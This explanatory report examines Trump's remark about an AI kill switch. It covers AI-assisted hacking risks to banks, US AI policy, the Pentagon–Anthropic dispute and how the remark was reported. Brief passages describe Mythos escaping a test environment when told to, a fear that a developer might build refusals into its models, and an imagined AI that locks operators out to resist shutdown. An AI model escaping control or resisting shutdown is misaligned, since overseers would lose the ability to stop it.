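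This was premature. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rated GLM-5.2's hacking abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, which had managed only two Firefox exploits. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones.

By autumn, open-weight models had nearly reached the level of Mythos Preview in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the GLM-5.3 model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models, level with those of March or April. Epoch AI's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. They gave it fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and it turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This was easier than finding a new flaw, because a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is.

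In December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had matched Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic considered only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights in November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards.

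Anthropic reported that its newer models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, equalled or beat Mythos 5 across its hacking tests. In October the company replaced the Glasswing arrangement with a programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access and have fewer requests blocked than the public does. It moved existing Glasswing members to a level called Specialized Access.

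## How a model that finds software flaws could endanger banks

The emergency meeting that Bartiromo asked Trump about took place on Tuesday 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bessent and Powell summoned bank chief executives at short notice to the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names five of them: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, but his bank was already a launch partner in Project Glasswing.

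Most accounts of what the bankers heard come from unnamed people, who say Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting. In Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), he makes it sound fairly routine, saying the bankers were already in town and Bessent took them through the risks. But he also told Fox News there was "definitely a sense of urgency".

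Regulators class all the banks they summoned as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could damage the whole financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Trump's comment a week later, "Not systemic", is hard to reconcile with their interpretation.

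Other central banks also acted quickly. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. A group convened by the Bank of England met on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). But three weeks later the Bank of England issued a joint warning with the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Their statement said that frontier models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and that firms that had neglected basic security would become increasingly exposed.

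Banks in the euro area did not have Mythos. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB) told them in May that this was "not an excuse for inaction", according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, later gave the largest banks until the end of October to submit plans. She wanted faster repairs and closer oversight of technology suppliers, among other things, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells Europe’s big banks to plan for AI cyber threats*.

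### From a software flaw to a run on a bank

The disaster these officials feared would happen in stages, and the evidence for the early stages is much better than for the later ones.

The danger starts with a flaw in software that a bank uses. Banks run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, and Mythos had found flaws in all the major ones. Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's published examples came from a financial institution, although one browser attack could have let a hacker's website read data from the victim's bank. Stronger evidence came in May, when Reuters reported that large American banks with access to Mythos were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had flagged. A flaw that a bank repairs before attackers discover it no longer endangers the bank. The International Monetary Fund also pointed out in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence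 Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) that software written only for banks is harder to attack than open-source software, but it expected this protection to erode quickly.

Someone then has to turn the flaw into an attack, and usually nobody does. In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, could confirm attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. That is 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for flaws of all kinds.

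But attackers don't have to discover a flaw themselves. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). They attributed the rise mainly to flaws that software makers had already disclosed and fixed. Attackers may be using AI to identify a flaw from its published fix, as Epoch AI's researchers did with Firefox, and then attacking anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

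Banks can be slow to install software repairs, sometimes for good reasons. A faulty change to a payment system can stop payments, so engineers have to test it first. Some old systems come from makers that no longer issue repairs. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers are known to have used. That figure is not specific to banks, but Seo and Park (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Financial News* that the country's banks were finding about 1,000 flaws a year and had left some unrepaired into a third year.

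A bank that can't repair a machine in time can still disconnect it, or wall it off so that an intruder can't reach other machines. It may have to act quickly. The IMF paper *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they enter to others on the network.

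In October 2026, attackers suspected of using AI hit seven South Korean financial firms within a few days. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) reports that the attacks exposed information on more than 67,000 people and that Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana banks were among the victims. The attackers got in through peripheral systems such as loan agents' websites. *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (Pape, 2026) describes the apparent failures as ordinary security lapses, so the attackers may not have needed anything as capable as Mythos.

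Loan agents are only one kind of outside firm that can expose a bank. Many banks also rent computers from the same few cloud companies and build on the same open-source code. Adrian and colleagues worry more about attackers using one flaw against many institutions at nearly the same time than about new kinds of attack. Pape (2026) reports a small example in *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms*. In August, New York's financial regulator acknowledged that a flaw in one supplier's software had affected some of the companies it oversees. A bank can limit the damage by giving each supplier as little access as possible, but replacing a cloud company during an attack would be much harder.

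The last stage, in which customers lose confidence and withdraw their money, has the least evidence behind it. Adrian and colleagues cite a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's payment system and a February 2025 outage in the ECB's as evidence that a breakdown can spill over into core markets. Neither was an attack or caused a bank run. The IMF's analysis suggests that losses from an extreme attack could leave banks short of funding, but this is a projection.

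Governments also have ways to stop a run. Deposit insurance repays most customers if their bank fails, and a central bank can lend cash to a sound bank. Neither would help much if the bank had lost its record of who owned what. A run therefore seems most plausible if several banks could not show customers their balances for days, and much less plausible after a leak of personal data like the one in South Korea.

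### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

An invented example shows why the speed of repair matters. Suppose AI tools find 100 serious flaws a week in software that banks use, and engineers repair 20. The backlog grows by 80 a week, so after ten weeks 800 flaws are open. If attackers can exploit 1.4 per cent of those, they will have about 11 ways in. If engineers had repaired 40 a week, 600 flaws would be open and attackers would have about 8 ways in. If the tools found nothing more after the tenth week, engineers repairing 20 a week would still need 40 weeks to clear the 800.

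The 1.4 per cent figure comes from VulnCheck. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives about 48,000 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, so if the total doubles, the number exploited doubles too, in this case to about 1,400. Google's figure of 141 is a tenth of that, so the two companies must be counting differently. The percentage also covers every recorded flaw, including many that nobody would bother to attack, so it is only a rough guide to the danger from serious flaws in a bank's software.

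Anthropic's published figures on the flaws it has found in open-source software show how far repairs have fallen behind. By 2 November it had 37,966 findings, many of them still unchecked. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Garrity adds in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000 since September, while the number fixed had grown by 15.

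The true position is somewhat better. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared Garrity's figures with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers have repaired, whether or not they told Anthropic. That is still only about one in eight of those reported. The ledger also leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made quietly in their own products, and presumably those that banks made in theirs. Some of the open reports may not need a repair. Of the 34 reports they had assessed or published, curl's maintainers rejected 19 and rated six as minor.

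Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people to check what the models find. In October Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000. After Anthropic reviews a flaw, a maintainer has to confirm it, write a fix and release it before a bank can begin testing the new version on its own systems.

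### The case that AI makes banks safer

Trump told Bartiromo twice that AI could make banking safer. He didn't explain how, but there is a good argument for it. A bank's engineers can run the same models on their own code, which outsiders usually can't read, before the software goes into use. They can also repair a flaw without working out how to exploit it. A properly repaired flaw is useless to every attacker, including one with a better model.

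Firefox is a good example of what defenders can do. Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos, found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. That equals almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox in 2025.

AI can also watch a bank's network for intruders. If attackers need only half an hour to spread, a program that isolates a suspicious machine within seconds could stop them before security staff have time to investigate. The British authorities told firms to consider such defences.

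Some evidence from 2026 supports Trump. A VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI had so far helped people find flaws more than it had helped attackers exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

AI has been less useful for repairing flaws than for finding them. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom blocked every way to reach a flaw without also changing how the program behaved. Some of their repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Newer models may do better, but a bank would be unwise to put an AI-written repair into its payment system before a skilled engineer had checked it.

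Trump's claim is most convincing for a bank like JPMorgan, which had early access to Mythos and can afford the engineers to fix the flaws it finds. A small bank with old software may have to wait for its supplier to fix flaws, however good AI becomes at finding them.

### What a kill switch could stop

A kill switch would be most useful while an attacker still needed the model. If a criminal were using a model on Anthropic's servers to search a bank's software, the company could stop the search by closing the account or, in an emergency, switching off the model for everyone. The criminal could then try another company's model or download an open-weight one, which nobody could take back.

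Switching off the model would not undo what it had already produced. A list of flaws is just text and an exploit is an ordinary program, so both can be used without the model that wrote them. In the invented example, switching off every model in the tenth week would leave all 800 flaws open, and the engineers would have to repair them without AI. It also would not make suppliers work faster or reassure customers who had come to withdraw their savings.

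Switching the model off could even make an attack worse. If many banks used the same model to watch for intruders, they would all be less protected at once. The company could avoid this by closing only the attacker's account, if it could tell which account that was.

Bartiromo had asked about agents, and a kill switch could do more against an agent carrying out the attack itself. If the agent depended on a model on a company's servers, cutting off its access could stop the attack partway through. But someone would first have to notice the intruder, recognise it as an AI agent and trace it to the right company. If the agent spread as fast as the attackers in CrowdStrike's estimate, the bank would have about half an hour before it reached other machines. An order from Washington would probably come too late to protect the first bank, but it might protect banks attacked later.

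## The administration's AI policy before the interview

As of April 2026, Congress had never passed a law authorizing the government to order an AI shutdown, and the White House was not asking for one. Trump's AI policy was known as deregulatory. He had ended the reports that President Biden wanted from AI companies, and he was trying to stop the states from writing their own rules.

### The duties that Trump repealed

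In October 2023, Biden signed an order on AI that directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on very powerful general-purpose models they were training or planned to train (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own definition, this mostly meant models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

The companies had to tell the government how they protected the training and the model weights from theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Biden's order named some of the abilities of concern, including finding software vulnerabilities, writing exploits for them and self-replicating. Anyone with a large enough cluster of computers had to report its location and computing power. Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to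 report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models that could help with hacking.

These measures dealt only with information. A company did not need a licence to train or release a model. It had to report test results showing that its model could break into banks, but the order gave nobody the power to stop the release or switch the model off later.

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any of it that might hinder American dominance in AI, and to grant exemptions from anything they could not undo at once. The advisers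 also had 180 days to write an action plan. Trump's order placed no duties on companies and contained nothing about stopping a model.

The repeal may have mattered for Mythos, because Biden's rules would have required Anthropic to report its hacking tests to the government if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. Without that requirement, officials depended on Anthropic to warn them voluntarily, and the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before it gave anyone outside the company access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

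### What the Action Plan cut and what it kept

The White House published its AI plan in July 2025. The unofficial copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists many tasks for federal agencies and almost none for companies. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". Agencies that funded AI were to consider a state's AI rules before giving it money. Officials were also to review investigations begun under Biden by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, for any that burdened AI too heavily. The White House justified these steps by saying that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

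The White House also wanted more American open-weight models, and left the decision to publish a model's weights to its developer. It argued that many businesses have data too sensitive to send to another company's servers, and that American open models could become the standard abroad. More open models would mean more models that a kill switch could not shut down.

But the plan kept much of what others would call safety policy. CAISI, the testing centre, was to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, including their usefulness for cyberattacks. It would do so "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the plan gave it no power to demand a model or to block one. The White House argued that because American models were ahead, foreign adversaries would probably soon have models with the same dangers. This was right about hacking, at which a Chinese open-weight model had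 caught up with Mythos 5 by December 2026.

The plan also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for a centre where companies could share warnings about threats to AI security. The part closest to a kill switch dealt with emergencies. The White House wanted the teams that respond to cyberattacks to prepare for AI failures too, and wanted agencies to update their written procedures. If a bank's AI system went wrong, such a team might help the bank contain the damage. The plan gave no one the power to order the developer to stop the model.

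The White House wanted stricter enforcement of export controls. It proposed new controls on components of the machines that make chips, and it asked officials to explore chips that can confirm which country they are in. Like the hardware control that Nitzberg suggested, such a chip would report to someone other than its owner. But it would be meant to catch smugglers, and knowing a chip's location does not stop the model running on it.

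### The campaign against state laws

With so few federal rules, the states were the main source of new law on AI. Trump tried to change that on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state's law, so he relied on lawsuits and money.

Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It could argue, for example, that a state was regulating commerce beyond its borders. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws. States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money, though not the part that pays to build connections. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions for their own grants. A state that already had such a law could still get a grant by agreeing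 not to enforce the law during the grant period.

Trump's example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false answers. But the order could reach much further. If a state required every AI developer to keep a working kill switch, the Commerce Department could list the law as onerous, the task force could sue, and the state could lose some of its broadband money. Officials might have decided to leave such a law alone, but the order did not protect it.

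In the same order, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models. The standard was a possible substitute for some of what he had repealed, although its stated purpose was to override conflicting state laws.

The order also called for a proposal to Congress, and the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 20 March 2026. Its recommendations bound nobody and directed no agency to act, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out. The White House asked Congress to override state laws that put undue burdens on AI, and to leave regulation to existing agencies instead of creating a new one. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, but they could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer for a crime that someone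 else committed with its model.

The White House wanted Congress to ensure that the security agencies had enough technical skill to understand what frontier models could do. The agencies would then plan for any dangers in consultation with the developers. The White House did not ask for a power to stop a model. This was its position when Bartiromo interviewed Trump 25 days later.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

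Over the same winter, the administration used some of its strongest powers against the AI company Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses.

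Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that the law had not anticipated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not want a supplier to have a veto over the military. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", meaning a danger to national security, and cut it off from government work, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

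An hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on his social network and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. He said he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply if it did not help during that time. Hegseth then announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. On 2 March Bessent said the Treasury was also dropping Anthropic's products. Five weeks later he summoned the bank chiefs to talk about Mythos.

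The Pentagon justified the label partly on the grounds that Anthropic might use a kill switch. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits in California, found no evidence for this. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see how the military uses the model, alter it or shut it down.

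Anthropic filed two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two different laws. In the first, Lin issued an injunction on 26 March and the government appealed a week later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The second went to the federal appeals court in Washington, where three judges refused on 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos, to suspend the second label while they considered the case. They were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. When Trump spoke to Bartiromo, his government was fighting Anthropic in both courts and had just warned the banks about its new model.

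The administration was also interested in using Anthropic's Mythos model. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it, and according to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Judge Lin later took this as a sign that officials did not believe Anthropic would sabotage its own software. On 27 August she ruled for the company, finding that the government had illegally punished it for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law that Congress wrote to keep hostile sabotage out of military systems.

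The Washington court reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's finding about models the Pentagon already had does not fully address this fear, because Anthropic could in theory build a refusal into the next one. But Lin also found no articulable basis for believing that the company would do so.

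Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, defended the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a good reason to buy from another company, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to forbid a military contractor to use Claude for non-military work.

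On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

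### Whether the remark contradicted the policy

Trump's call for a kill switch arguably conflicted with his administration's earlier policy. Someone would have to decide which models the switch covers, developers would have to maintain a way to stop them, and officials would have to know enough about a model to recognise an emergency. This seems to require placing duties on AI companies, and Trump had spent his term removing such duties. He had repealed a reporting requirement that would have given officials information about models' hacking abilities. His proposals to Congress contained no shutdown power and would have stopped states from requiring developers to build a switch.

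Later events give this view some support. When Trump ordered a voluntary review of new models in June, NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that more powerful models, Mythos in particular, had led the White House to "reverse course". The Congressional Research Service noted that some tasks in the June order resembled those in Biden's. If the White House did change its mind that spring, Trump's answer to Bartiromo may have been an early sign. But because the June review was voluntary, he still had not accepted the kind of obligation that a government kill switch would need.

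The two are arguably compatible, because a rule everyone must follow every day is different from a power the government rarely uses. American companies can usually trade abroad without asking permission, but in a declared emergency the president can block particular transactions with foreigners. Similarly, a government could let developers train and release what they liked and still be able to halt a model that was attacking banks. It might need this power more than a stricter government would, since it would not have checked the model before release.

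Nothing in Trump's orders or proposals ruled out an AI kill switch. He opposed creating a new rule-making agency, but an existing department could order a shutdown. Agencies already had instructions in the Action Plan to prepare for AI failures.

The quarrel with Anthropic also shows that the administration was willing to coerce an AI company. It gives the second case only limited support, because it was over contract terms. It also gives AI companies a reason to fear a kill switch. An official who can shut down a model in an emergency can threaten to do so in a negotiation, unless the law clearly defines an emergency and lets a judge check whether there is one.

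The administration justified light rules by pointing to competition with China. Trump wrote in the December order that America was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and that to win, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Complying with rules takes time and money, and a Chinese company that does not have to follow them can use that time to catch up.

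This is a better argument against licensing than against a kill switch, because a licence delays even harmless models, while a kill switch delays only those that someone decides to stop. Developers would still have to build and test the switch, though, and a foreign hospital might choose a Chinese open-weight model rather than depend on one that Washington could turn off.

The remark probably went further than the policy without contradicting it. If Trump only meant that companies should be able to stop their own agents, he had no reason to change the policy. If he meant that the government should be able to order a shutdown, he could have kept opposing licensing and a new agency, but he would have had to accept some new duties for developers.

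## How the remark was reported and how people responded

Reuters reported Trump's answer on the day of the broadcast, and other outlets worked from its version. The Reuters story, by Chiacu and Heavey, opened with Trump acknowledging the risk to the banking system and calling for government safeguards. It first mentioned the kill switch in the third paragraph. The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran the story under the headline "Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks".

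This is a fair summary for a story of a few short paragraphs, but it makes Trump look more worried than he was. Chiacu and Heavey quoted him as saying "Yeah, probably" when Bartiromo asked whether AI could undermine confidence in the banks. They left out "Not systemic, we'll work it out", his answer to a similar question a few minutes earlier. They also ended the kill-switch quotation after "There should be", although in the Senate Democrats transcript Trump immediately adds "but let me say we're leading in AI".

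Reuters also left out the word "agents". Bartiromo had asked about a kill switch for "some of these AI agents", and Chiacu and Heavey wrote that the question was about "AI technology". Her phrase was vague, but it limited the switch to some systems. Without it, readers could easily think that Trump wanted a way to turn off AI in general.

### Danger becomes trust

The worst error came a day later in India. Business Today's *AI makes banking “better, safer and more secure”* (2026) reported that Fox had asked Trump whether AI "could be trusted for the banking system", and that he had answered "Yeah, probably." He had actually been agreeing that AI might undermine confidence in banks, so the article reversed the meaning of his answer.

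The magazine credited Reuters, which had reported the question correctly, so the mistake probably happened when someone rewrote the Reuters story. "Confidence" became "trust" and "undermine" was dropped. The article's next sentence still begins "But he also added", followed by Trump's words about making banks safer. In the interview, Trump's "but" contrasted a benefit with a danger, while in Business Today it joins two favorable remarks about AI, which might have warned a careful reader that something was missing.

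The headline contains a similar but smaller error. Trump said that AI "could" be the kind of technology that makes banking safer, but the headline states that it does.

Another article, the undated *Donald Trump Flags AI Risks in Banking, Backs Safeguards*, reports that Trump said AI could likely be trusted in banking. It omits both the question and the quotation, so its readers cannot check the report, while Business Today's readers could at least compare the answer with the question. Both articles add, in similar words, that governments should be able to shut down AI to prevent misuse, so one may well have copied the other. Trump mentioned neither misuse nor governments in his answer.

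Some writers led with the kill switch. The crypto news site CoinGape put it in the headline, but in the article, *Anthropic Mythos*, Adeyemi wrote only that Trump agreed there should be safeguards, "possibly in the form of a kill switch". That qualification, which people who saw only the headline would have missed, is reasonable because Bartiromo had asked two questions at once.

### From a kill switch to "regulations"

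The American public radio network NPR used the remark as evidence that the White House was changing its mind about AI. In a report carried by WVXU on 14 May, NPR's Deepa Shivaram said that Trump had revoked Biden's safeguards. She then played a recording of him saying "we have to be careful with it" and followed it with "there should be", from later in the same interview. The quotations come from different answers, and together they sound more like a settled position than either does in the transcript.

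Eight days later, Shivaram left out the kill switch and told listeners that Trump had said "there should be regulations around AI", according to the transcript published by WLRN (2026), a public radio station in Florida. Trump did not say that to Bartiromo. When he mentioned regulation in that interview, he was boasting of "the biggest regulation cuts in history".

Her paraphrase has some basis, since a government would need some rules to order shutdowns. But a listener would probably have understood "regulations" to mean the licensing and testing requirements that Trump had opposed for more than a year.

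### Where the threat to humanity came from

Some people believed that Trump had warned of a danger to the human race, although he and Bartiromo had talked about banks. An early example is *The Kill Switch Mandate Architectural Necessity in Artificial General Intelligence Risk Mitigation*, an undated web page that apparently went up within a day or so of the broadcast. It refers to politicians "like Donald Trump" who "warn of an existential threat to humanity".

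It is unclear whether this page started the idea or repeated it. The writer may have been thinking of Trump's older comments, such as his 2024 remark that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". The phrase "kill switch" may also have been enough to suggest the idea. Many people first met the phrase in stories about machines that turn on their makers, so someone who read only that Trump wanted a kill switch could easily assume he had that danger in mind.

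The table compares six versions of the remark with the transcript.

| Report | Headline | What Trump wants or warns of | Is it in the transcript? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiacu and Heavey, Reuters, as run in Malaysia | "Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks" | Government safeguards, with a kill switch as the example | Mostly. Bartiromo asked about safeguards and a kill switch in separate questions, and he gave one answer |
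| Business Today, India | "AI makes banking 'better, safer and more secure': US President Donald Trump" | A way for governments to control or shut down AI | In part. He agreed to a kill switch but did not say who should hold it. Nobody asked whether AI could be trusted |
| Adeyemi, CoinGape | "Trump Backs AI 'Kill Switch' as Crypto Firms Seek Access To AI Model" | Safeguards, possibly a kill switch | Mostly |
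| Undated article | *Donald Trump Flags AI Risks in Banking, Backs Safeguards* | Power to shut down AI that poses a threat or that people misuse | In part. He did not say that AI could be trusted in banking |
| Undated web page | *The Kill Switch Mandate Architectural Necessity in Artificial General Intelligence Risk Mitigation* | Warns of an existential threat to humanity | No |
| WLRN, United States, 22 May | Radio report | "Regulations around AI" | No |

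### The Future of Life Institute's welcome

The fullest response to the remark came from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. On 16 April the institute's Anthony Aguirre said that "President Trump is exactly right", because AI systems need an off-switch "to ensure humans never lose control over them". Keeping humans in control was Aguirre's reason for an off-switch, not Trump's.

Aguirre's main evidence was Mythos's skill at finding software flaws. This is good evidence that AI can help attackers but weaker evidence that people might lose control of AI, because an attacker who uses Mythos to break into a bank still controls it. Aguirre had a stronger argument for an off-switch in the chips, because a criminal with a stolen or downloaded model could strip out its software safeguards but would still need chips to run it.

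Aguirre and Trump also wanted different things from AI. Aguirre repeated his institute's opposition to highly superhuman AI but didn't mention Trump's boast about leading China. The omission is understandable, since Trump had just agreed with part of what Aguirre campaigns for.

In its monthly newsletter, *Mythos rattles Washington, Wall St., and Westminster*, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Trump had "publicly endorsed the idea" of a kill switch, and told readers that the subject had been the banks. It also wrote that Mythos had escaped its test environment and emailed a researcher "all unprompted", although the researchers had told the model to try to escape.

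The newsletter also mentioned an incident that is a simpler case for a kill switch. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that outsiders got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, reportedly by guessing a web address. If they were only using the model on somebody else's servers, closing that access would have stopped them without special chips or a new law.

By 5 May the institute was describing Trump's remark more cautiously. In a statement on reports that the White House was considering a working group to oversee testing of new models, Hardin (2026) wrote that the president had voiced "some measure of support" for a kill switch, which describes the interview better than "endorsed".

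The institute was looking for allies on both the left and the right that month. Its chair, Max Tegmark, joined Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on the existential threat of AI and discussed the subject the same day on the show of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The institute was trying to persuade Republicans that limits on AI were not a left-wing idea, so a press release about Trump's three words made sense even if he had not thought much about them.

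### Commentators, companies and critics

Political commentators were more interested in Mythos than in the interview. On 17 April *The Economist* called Anthropic's announcement "the watershed" and predicted the end of America's "free-wheeling treatment of AI". In the passage quoted in Political Wire's *America Wakes Up to AI's Dangerous Power* (2026), the magazine attributed this change to voters' growing resentment of AI and to the new models' threat to national security, which unnerved officials who had previously worried more about overregulation.

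GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* made a similar argument later in April. It contrasted the light rules the White House had proposed on 20 March with the alarm after Mythos appeared less than three weeks later. If these writers were right, Trump's answer reflected a change that Mythos had already set off, and he might have answered anyone else similarly that week.

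Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked about security experts' warnings that Mythos could make complex cyberattacks more powerful, but we can't infer from this what the company thought of a kill switch.

Some of the industry's opposition became visible in May, when Trump was about to sign an executive order on AI. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until late March, called him to object, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks believes that any federal regulation will harm American innovation. The signing did not go ahead as planned. The order would have had practical consequences for AI companies, while the remark to Bartiromo had none, so their objections in May are a better guide to how they might receive an actual kill-switch law than what they said or didn't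 say in April.

Critics of kill switches also had more to argue against once there was a bill. At the end of July, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the conservative magazine Washington Examiner, attacked the AI Kill Switch Act. It opens with an imagined AI system that has disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air, is attacking the electricity grid, and has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. The article treats such scenarios as science fiction that inspired the bill.

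The passwords in that story are a problem for supporters, because operators can't use a switch they can't reach. An attacker could also misuse a working switch. If hospitals and power companies came to depend on one model, for example, an attacker who controlled its kill switch could disrupt all of them at once.

These objections apply to Trump's remark as much as to the bill, though the article was not aimed at the remark. They are strongest against a single switch that turns off a whole model for everyone. A bank that can disconnect one of its own agents when it misbehaves runs much less risk, and Bartiromo may have been asking only about that kind of switch.

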